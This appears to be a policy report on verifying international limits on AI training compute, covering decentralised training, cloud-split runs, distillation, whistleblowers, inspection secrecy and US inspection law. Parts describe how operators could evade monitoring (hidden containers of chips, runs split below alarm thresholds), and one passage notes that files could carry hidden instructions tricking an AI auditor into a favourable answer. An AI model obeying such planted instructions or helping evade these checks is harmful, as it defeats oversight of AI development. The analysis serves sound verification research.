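Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, shows how small a capable cluster already is. It is training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the end date for the main training. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 Nvidia racks for about three months and comes to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. About 870 H100s could do the same work in that time. Marin publishes its code, data and results as it goes. Satellites would probably miss a secret run of the same size, even though it would be well above the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues'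 draft treaty.

### What still works when the limit falls

A compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve if it is to keep covering the same capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over four years. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that only the search for hidden chips breaks down as the limit falls.

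Known chips are kept in buildings where inspectors monitor each one with cameras and meters, so the monitoring covers even violations that need only a few chips. As a last resort, someone can cut the building's power. New chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, or stop production altogether. If tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

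But that search has little chance of finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records don't help much either. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 MW.

The argument about new chips is convincing as long as production stays concentrated, but the one about known chips is weaker than it seems, because a smaller run is also easier to hide inside a large site. At Colossus 2, a verifier needs a hundred times as many random samples to catch a run of 10^24 FLOP as to catch one of 10^26. This is still practical, since the samples would make up less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the site's work. Imprecise checks are a bigger problem. If a check leaves 1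 per cent of the site's computation unexplained, about the level of current prototypes, that share could contain some 190 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. Cutting the site's power would prevent these runs but also stop all the permitted work.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but a recent experiment casts doubt on that exclusion. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 machines trained over the internet in 40 days. Most were consumer machines, and their owners could join or leave at any time. For each unit of computing power, the network did 63 per cent as much training as a centralised cluster of H100s.

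Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with 500 billion tokens this run came to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, above the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring. At the same pace, about 1,800 such machines could reach 10^24 FLOP in 289 days, and a government could probably buy that many without attracting attention. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 180,000. Leaving out consumer cards is therefore reasonable if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, but not if it is 10^24. Including them would mean tracking a product that people buy for games.

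### Training across many sites

For a long time, scattered chips were of little use for training because they have to exchange so much data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips update each other several times a second as the weights change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, exchanging one update for a model with 671 billion parameters would take eight days, and the whole training about 5,000 years.

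Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic, and most large projects combine them:

- Exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes.
- Send each number with fewer digits.
- Send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.
- Split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes on only compressed intermediate results. No machine then needs enough memory for the whole model.

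In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the first three methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. From every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, each with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so total traffic fell about 4,400-fold. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

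Splitting a training run among many sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that spreading DiLoCo from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one. On the same curve, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much. With that penalty, a government that divided a run of 10^26 FLOP among 100 sites would need 25,000 H100s for 289 days, or 250 at each site. The penalty may shrink. *SPICE* (November 2026) reports that adding sites reduces model quality less if each site exchanges fewer numbers with more partners.

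Satellites would probably miss sites of 250 chips, but 25,000 chips would still be unaccounted for in the sales records. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. It also proposes limiting the connection speed between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that text can get through but training updates can't. Covenant-72B suggests that such a limit would have to be very tight, because its participants needed an upload speed of no more than 110 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, deliberately on the high side, that 128 chips serving text would send out about 410 megabits a second, so a limit that allowed that much text would also allow training.

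### How far scattered training trails the frontier

| Run | Where it trained | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model | 330 machines on the internet, mostly consumer | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 groups of at least eight chips, on the internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 48 chips in five data centres | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
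| Marin, for comparison | One cluster of 11 racks | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest training run of its kind, and no larger completed one appears to have followed. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Cruz describes the run in *Orion-100B* as a test of the method and says his company stopped it after two days to save money. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on a test of general knowledge, although Meta trained Llama 2 70B on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) likens Covenant-72B to a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

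In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used one-thousandth as much computation as leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close that gap, and the leading companies have advanced since. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. It still doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips.

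For a rule with a fixed limit, however, the distance to that limit matters more than the distance to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP. At 20-fold growth a year, such runs would reach 10^26 FLOP by early 2028. The trend may not last that long, since Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs.

Large companies, by contrast, spread training out because they need more electricity than one place can supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats their networks separately from community projects on the internet. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Epoch AI sketches a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, though it expects companies to enlarge single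 sites first.

A company's sites are large enough to find and have a single owner, so a verifier can add up their records. The verifier has to do this because a run could stay below the limit at every site and still exceed it in total. A volunteer network may have no single owner. In Agora's design, no participant ever holds the whole model, so a regulator that wanted to test it would have nobody to ask for the weights.

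### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A customer can also scatter a run by renting chips from several companies. If it rented 1,000 H100s from each of ten providers for 289 days, each provider would see a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, and an alarm set at a quarter of the limit would not go off at any of them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations a second with very fast internal connections. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has about a hundredth of that computing power.

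Providers' billing records already contain much of the necessary evidence, and Ansari notes that providers also collect data on power draw and network use. But nobody combines the records of different companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at code or data. A shared register could do the same across all providers. In the example, it would show one customer with 2.9 million chip-days.

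A customer that wanted to hide would rent through ten companies with different names. Providers would have to identify the people who ultimately own each company, and whoever runs the register would have to look for other links, such as common payment accounts. Network data might be the best clue. If rented clusters at several providers send each other a burst of data every 20 minutes, as Covenant-72B's participants did, they are probably working on the same model. Investigators would still need other evidence, because backups and ordinary software also run on schedules.

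A shared register would do little about providers in countries that don't take part and nothing about chips that an operator owns, so it would add very little against a foreign government with its own chips. It would also list every provider's customers, which is information competitors would value. It still seems well worth having as a domestic measure against companies that split their orders to stay below a limit.

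### Capabilities that the training total leaves out

Even a perfect count of the computation used to train a model can miss much of what made it capable. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, built INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. A rule that counts only a developer's own computation would leave out the existing model's training. More than 800 machines took part, and at most sites a verifier would have seen only inference, because the machines there generated attempts at problems and did not update the weights. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts used four times as much computation as updating the weights.

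Compute counts miss even more in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefits from training that someone else paid for. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of such answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which 100 H100s finish in about 13 hours. The new model may be much weaker than the original, but its training is far below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so the limit would not capture the transfer. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own figures, and that none has an independent way to check whether a developer used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a limit.

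Users can then improve the results further by using more computation at inference, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that gain can be.

Drafters could count the computation used to train the original model and the teacher towards the new model's total. This is feasible for the original model if developers keep the linked transcripts that Shavit proposed. It is much harder for the teacher, because the teacher's answers are ordinary text that anyone can copy, edit and mix with other data.

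Another option is a separate, lower limit for later training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cap it at 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of existing proposals. The two thresholds are consistent, since 16 H100s would need about six months to reach the cap. But distillation on the scale of the example would use only a fiftieth of the compute the cap allows, and inspectors would have to deal with every laboratory that owns two ordinary H100 servers.

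### Ideas, small experiments and code

The research that makes training more efficient often needs few chips. Before Orion-100B, Cruz's team ran more than 700 experiments over about nine months on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments processed almost 15 trillion tokens in total, which took roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The average experiment would have taken one H100 less than six days. By the end, the system was about ten times faster.

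Marin's researchers trained four smaller models before their main run, using about 1 per cent as much computation. They noticed a warning sign of instability and corrected the problem before the main run. A limit on large runs would allow all these experiments, and their results would keep reducing the amount of computation needed for a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on certain research could slow this down. Such a ban would be extremely hard to verify. Coming up with an idea uses no electricity that inspectors could measure, and the code for a better training method may be a few hundred lines long. A log of one chip's activity over a few days is also easy to overlook among millions of others.

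Inspectors could visit the developers instead of the data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes reviews of code, audits of documents and training records, and interviews with important staff. It also points out that a developer could hide the code or move the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. An inspector who finds nothing in the code archive therefore can't rule out that relevant code exists elsewhere.

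### What people can reveal

People know things that meters cannot measure, such as why a team ran an experiment or whether a second team exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims.

The United States already pays for such information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. They lived in a country whose courts protected them and whose government wanted the information. But an engineer in a secret state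 programme would have to contact a foreign inspector, and perhaps leave the country with their family, before collecting a reward.

Secret programmes can prevent staff from contacting inspectors at all. Regular interviews partly solve this, because inspectors approach the employees, and being interviewed does not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could question members of a team separately about what they worked on in a given month, then compare the answers with each other and with the chip logs. The interviews would have to be private, and the inspectors would have to choose whom to interview. A government could still coach its staff or leave people who know about a secret project off the staff list.

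Human sources are also less likely to expose a project as it shrinks. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. A project with 500 insiders then has a 99 per cent chance of exposure, but one with 20 has only an 18 per cent chance. A government would choose those 20 for their loyalty and tell most of them only part of the plan.

Employment records can provide leads even if nobody talks. Several proposals, including Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would monitor where AI researchers work. If a dozen specialists in training large models left their jobs within a few months and none named a new employer, investigators would have reason to look more closely. A register of researchers would mostly list people who have done nothing wrong, and it would miss anyone who learned the skills recently or in secret. Payments for chips and salaries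 can also provide leads, though shell companies can disguise them.

A tip is most useful to inspectors when it includes a location they can inspect. Satellites cannot distinguish a container holding 100 chips from other containers, but an employee can give inspectors its address so they can count the chips and examine the logs. If inspectors have no right to visit at short notice, the operator can deny the accusation. Rewards for tips also attract false reports, so inspectors need these visits to clear innocent operators.

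Inspectors looking for a secret idea or a small experiment may have nothing to examine except people and their notes. Even these sources will become scarcer if AI agents write the code and run the experiments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. According to the paper, this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but possibly very hard for more capable ones. An operator that trains its own model in secret could leave the refusal out.

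## Protecting secrets during inspection

An inspector who interviews engineers, reads chip logs or re-runs training will also learn things unrelated to the agreement, some of which a rival might value more than the agreement itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The same trade-off is one reason the first nuclear test-ban treaty, in 1963, did not cover underground explosions.

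### What each kind of evidence gives away

A detailed check can expose model weights, training methods, customer data, military work and weaknesses in a site's security. Which of these are at risk depends on which evidence the inspectors examine.

| Evidence | What it can also expose |
|---|---|
| Power readings and telemetry | When a developer runs experiments, how often its hardware fails |
| Full network traffic | Customers' prompts and replies, training data, engineers' logins |
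| Re-running of samples | Weights, training code, data and settings |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, ways around the model's safeguards |
| Job logs and interviews | Research plans, military customers |
| Visits to the building | Layout, bottlenecks, gaps in security |

Network taps that send out only fingerprints, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, keep the content of the traffic inside the site. But Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, that even a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, the reports could indicate when the laboratory's next model is due.

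Customer data belong to people who never agreed to an inspection. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that judges whether an employee is fit for work. The employer wants to know that the conclusion follows from the medical records, but should not see the records. A verifier who re-runs thousands of a model's replies has the same problem with customer data.

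### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). But instrument readings did not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

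The Americans at first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as enough and, according to TIME, reduced the number to seven in February 1963. Moscow offered two or three. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three would be tantamount to spying. A misunderstanding made matters worse. The Soviets believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four in conversations without an interpreter, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

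The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that the difference between three and seven inspections had no qualitative significance for either country. If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100 tremors a year. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 3 per cent chance of catching a single secret test with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven, so neither number offers much assurance. The chances of catching at least one test in a series of ten are 27 and 53 per cent, so seven visits would have been a noticeably better deterrent against a testing programme. Inspectors who went to the most suspicious tremors first would have done better with either number.

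The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's relative weakness. Soviet and American scientists supported a less intrusive method, automatic earthquake recorders called "black boxes". President Kennedy refused to rely on them, telling Khrushchev that the two or three stations he had mentioned were far too few.

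On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. Ten days later, negotiators initialled a treaty that provided for no inspections. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where testing became routine.

### Better assurance, more exposure

Daley argues that this kind of conflict can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that is better at detecting a forbidden training run can also infer more secrets from the same data.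 The inspected government also has to consider what future software might find in data the verifier has stored.

The test-ban talks support part of this argument. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to recognise than the Geneva experts had thought. The data were misleading, but they complicated the negotiations, and conservative senators insisted on an ironclad system. Critics also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that this method was real, but that its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

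However, American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Another obstacle besides secrecy was that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to maintain a lead in nuclear weapons. Inspections that revealed no secrets would not have changed their minds. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead in AI similarly has little reason to agree to any monitoring.

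The comparison with AI holds best for ambiguous activity. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe, who contrast easily recognised missile silos with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but its use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's, and the same building may serve both customers and an intelligence agency.

An inspector checking whether a tremor was a nuclear test could look for signs of an explosion without seeing the bomb's design, whereas re-running a sample of AI training requires the secret code and weights. However, a computer can examine a secret, report one result and erase the rest, which no human inspector can do. Leaving out the hardest cases would also do more damage in an AI agreement than it did in the 1963 test ban treaty. That treaty reduced radioactive fallout even though underground tests continued, but if an AI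 agreement exempted military data centres, a government could move a forbidden training run into one.

Daley's main recommendation is that monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test the methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. For the later, comprehensive test-ban treaty, an international group of scientists spent two decades on such work, which is too slow for AI.

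### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to protect trade secrets in factories that might also make weapons. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host has to admit the inspectors but may limit what they see, an arrangement called managed access:

1. The host checks the inspectors' equipment, and the inspectors monitor the exits so that nobody can quietly remove evidence.
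2. The two sides negotiate which areas the inspectors may enter and what they may do there.
3. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to showing whether prohibited or controlled substances are present.
4. If the host withholds access to something, it has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers and follow cables with the screens off. If the operator covered a rack, it could offer a power reading instead. Before the visit, the operator would have to make sure that the inspectors' instruments could not record or transmit anything extra, and the inspectors would have to confirm that their plan of the building was accurate.

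Even if equipment were covered, inspectors would remember the layout, the cooling and the positions of the guards. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules are legally binding, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, but such rules can't remove what inspectors have learned. Covering equipment also leaves some doubt about what is underneath. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escorts at factory inspections to protect confidential information and to clear up doubts, and those duties can easily conflict.

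Managed access has rarely been used in a serious dispute. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies found that no state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years. Documents from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025) show that successive review conferences asked its staff to stay ready for one. Managed access is also poorly suited to finding out what chips computed last month, because an inspector can see the hardware but not its past computations.

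### Machines that answer only yes or no

Arms-control researchers designed information barriers for nuclear warheads, whose radiation can reveal how they are built. A detector measures the warhead, a computer inside the barrier compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only whether the warhead passed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can examine. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single comparison.

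Both sides need to inspect the machine before using it. The host has to be sure that it does not store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not built it to report a pass every time. They also have to agree on the criteria and test the machine on objects whose correct result they know.

For AI, the barrier might report only whether a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but if the verifier could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the size of the run to about a thousandth of the original range. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

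Questions about meaning are harder to restrict. In the Agentic Witnessing proposal, an AI auditor reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, but a verifier free to ask anything could learn whether the developer uses a particular training method. The developer could also hide instructions in the files that trick the auditor into giving a favourable answer.

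A bare "no" also does not show whether the cause was a real violation, a faulty sensor or a software mistake. To find out, the two sides would have to look at more of the evidence. An information barrier works well while everyone complies, but in a dispute the two sides must again choose between secrecy and assurance.

### A sealed cluster for checking

CIVET and TRIS can be simple because they perform small, fixed calculations. Re-running AI training takes fast chips and complex software that neither rival could fully inspect. Cankaya's design therefore does not require both sides to trust the same chips:

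1. The operator sets aside a guarded room in its own data centre for at least three small clusters from different suppliers. One is trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
2. The verifier sends in its request through an optical link that carries signals in only one direction. The operator supplies the matching records, and optical splitters give every cluster the same data.
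3. Each cluster re-runs the work. A simple, trusted computer gives the inputs to a fast but untrusted processor and withholds the result that the operator claimed, so the processor cannot just return the expected answer.
4. The clusters compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. The operator's equipment converts the answer from light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it at an irregular time. This removes messages hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier receives a copy of the outgoing signal and can check that the operator has not changed the answer.

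Before the room opens, both sides have to inspect the splitters, the one-way links, the cabling and the walls. Parts should be easy to replace so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning. Each side checks its own computers and assumes that the other's may be hostile. Software is also a risk, because three clusters with the same programming error could all fail in the same way.

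Even then, a dishonest device could leak one bit at a time by choosing whether to cause a fault. If the two sides tolerated one unexplained fault a week, the device could leak about 52 bits a year. That is too little to steal a model's weights, but enough to reveal dozens of facts such as whether the military uses a site. Cankaya regards even a few bits as potentially serious, and proposes starting an investigation when faults exceed a set limit. Secrets could also leak through radio signals, power lines or bribed inspectors, although a room with perhaps three racks is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

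Nobody has built the complete system. Aircraft already use redundant computers that compare their outputs, but mainly to protect against faults rather than spying. Cankaya also leaves open how to install the equipment and supply it with power securely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in 2024, and it remains difficult to build.

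With a checking room in every data centre, sensitive records stay on site, but there are many rooms to guard. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a single shared centre, which is easier to guard. But operators would have to send their records there, and one break-in could expose several companies' secrets. For leading models, separate rooms seem safer, at least while few sites need them.

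### How long the secrets matter

Some of this protection may be excessive for training methods, because secrets about them soon go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a secret method that halves the necessary computation is worth about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. A verifier could wait that long before re-running the work, relying on commitments made when the work was done to show that nobody had altered the records.

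But in a close race, seven months may be the whole lead. A rival that learned the method early could also combine it with its own improvements. Waiting protects the method but delays detection, and Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. A better compromise would be to check power and network records immediately and re-run sensitive samples later.

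Weights stay valuable for longer. Even if customers move to a newer model, the old one keeps its abilities, and a thief can fine-tune away its safeguards. Customer data can stay sensitive for a lifetime, because people cannot replace details such as their medical history. A weakness in a data centre's security remains useful to an attacker until someone repairs it. An agreement could therefore allow the release of summary figures on chip use after a few months, but weights and customers' conversations should never leave the operator's control.

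## The legal power to inspect

A verifier can use a sealed checking room only with a legal right to enter the building. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts apply it to businesses as well as homes. Congress has not passed a law specifically to let inspectors enter a data centre and find out what its chips computed, but court rulings about a plumbing firm, a junkyard and Los Angeles hotels give a fairly clear idea of what such a law could allow.

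### Entering a data centre

Nobody needs permission to look at a data centre from outside. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an inspector may observe whatever the public can observe, and the government may use whatever employees choose to report. That covers ordinary satellite images and tips from staff. The law on infrared images is a little less certain, because the Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police had searched a house by scanning it with a thermal camera. But *Kyllo* concerned a home and a device that the public did not generally use, whereas companies now sell thermal images of data centres.

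The law treats going inside a business differently. In September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency's selection process had picked it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The safety law allowed inspections without one, but five of the eight Supreme Court justices who heard the case agreed with Barlow.

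The warrant the Court required is much easier to get than one in a criminal case. The inspector can get it without suspecting a violation, by showing a judge that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in an industry. A verifier that picks sites at random, with probability proportional to their computing capacity, would already have such a plan.

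A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the operator, so the visit can still be a surprise. This matters more for AI than it did for Barlow. After he refused the inspection, the government took about three months to go to court, and he turned the inspector away again in January 1976. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a day, so inspectors would want to have the warrant before they arrived.

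In a few industries they need no warrant at all. In 1982, police inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and found stolen vehicles. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the inspection by six votes to three, because owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for such inspections:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
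2. The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant. It tells owners that inspections will take place and what they cover, and it limits the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

A law on large AI clusters could probably meet all three conditions. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest, which satisfies the first. On the second, the Court accepted that surprise was essential at junkyards because stolen parts pass through them quickly, and evidence of a computation can disappear even faster. Meeting the third is a matter of careful drafting.

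It is less clear whether AI data centres count as closely regulated at all. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels. The majority reasoned that running a hotel is not inherently dangerous, and that the licences, taxes and sanitary rules for hotels resemble those for many other businesses. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the judgment as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

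Data centres today look more like hotels than mines. They need building permits and often air-quality permits, but so do many factories, and most of their work is harmless. However, a new industry can still count as closely regulated. *Burger* repeats the point from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, that it would be absurd to exclude an industry such as nuclear power merely because its regulation is recent. If Congress licensed large AI clusters, required detailed records and scheduled regular inspections, their operators would be in much the same position as the junkyard owner in *Burger*. A law limited to clusters above a stated size would have a better chance of being upheld than one that covered every data centre.

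Congress could also avoid the argument by providing for warrants, with little burden on inspectors. State inspectors may need warrants anyway. New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under the state's constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a New York regulator could need a warrant where a federal one would not.

Inspectors who already have a right of entry cannot extend it to other purposes. An air-quality official can check a data centre's diesel generators, but a warrant limits the search to its stated purpose, which would not include examining chip logs.

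### Metering the power supply

The closest precedent for continuous metering concerns household electricity. The city of Naperville, Illinois, replaced its residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. It kept the readings for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the readings was a search of residents' homes. Refrigerators, televisions and lamps for growing plants each draw power in a recognisable pattern, so the readings can reveal when people eat, sleep or go out. Detectors of AI training also rely on recognisable patterns of power use.

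The court nevertheless allowed the metering without a warrant because nobody entered the homes, the city wanted to improve its electricity grid, and it had promised not to give the data to the police unless they had a warrant or court order. The judges noted that using too much electricity was "not yet a crime in Naperville". Kerr (2018) points out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that such metering might stop counting as a search once smart meters are in general public use.

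A data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a home, but the Naperville judgment is otherwise less helpful to a verifier than it looks. The court warned that shorter intervals could change its conclusion, and the whole-site detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed needs 1,800 readings in the time Naperville took one. Naperville's utility also wasn't trying to catch anyone, whereas a verifier installs a meter to detect violations that may lead to penalties.

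Congress should therefore not rely on this precedent. A statute could require meters at licensed clusters, state how often they take readings and who may see the data, and let an operator object before the meters are installed.

The government might also have to pay for the space that verification equipment occupies. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York owed a landlord compensation for requiring her to allow a cable company's permanent equipment on her building, however little room it took up. A verifier's meter or network tap could raise the same issue. The rent for a few boxes would be trivial compared with the cost of a data centre worth billions.

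### Demanding logs, code and weights

A verifier often needs records more than entry, and records are legally easier to obtain. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses and number plates, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court left the record-keeping duty in place but struck down the duty to show the register on demand, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before they faced punishment.

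By the same reasoning, Congress could require operators to log every job on a large cluster. An inspector could then demand the log with an administrative subpoena, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing. The operator could contest the subpoena before facing any penalty. Such subpoenas are common in American government. The Justice Department counted about 335 separate powers to issue them in 2002.

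The city argued that hotels would use the delay to falsify their registers. The Court replied that police could guard a register until the hearing, or obtain a warrant without warning the owner. For chip logs, a better solution is to require the operator to submit a commitment at the end of each day, so that the verifier can wait for a hearing. Daily commitments do not help with the contents of a chip's memory, which the operator can overwrite at any moment. A verifier that wants to examine memory would first need a warrant obtained without warning the operator.

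A demand for records also has to be specific. *Barlow's* emphasises that defining the scope of a search is particularly important for documents. An operator could well challenge a warrant for all its AI records, but would find it much harder to challenge one for a named cluster's logs from a specified week.

Code and model weights raise a further issue, because they are valuable property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data so that it could sell pesticides, and it objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them for public use. Whether it owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law had promised when the company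 submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It did not guarantee confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | It promised to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | It set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

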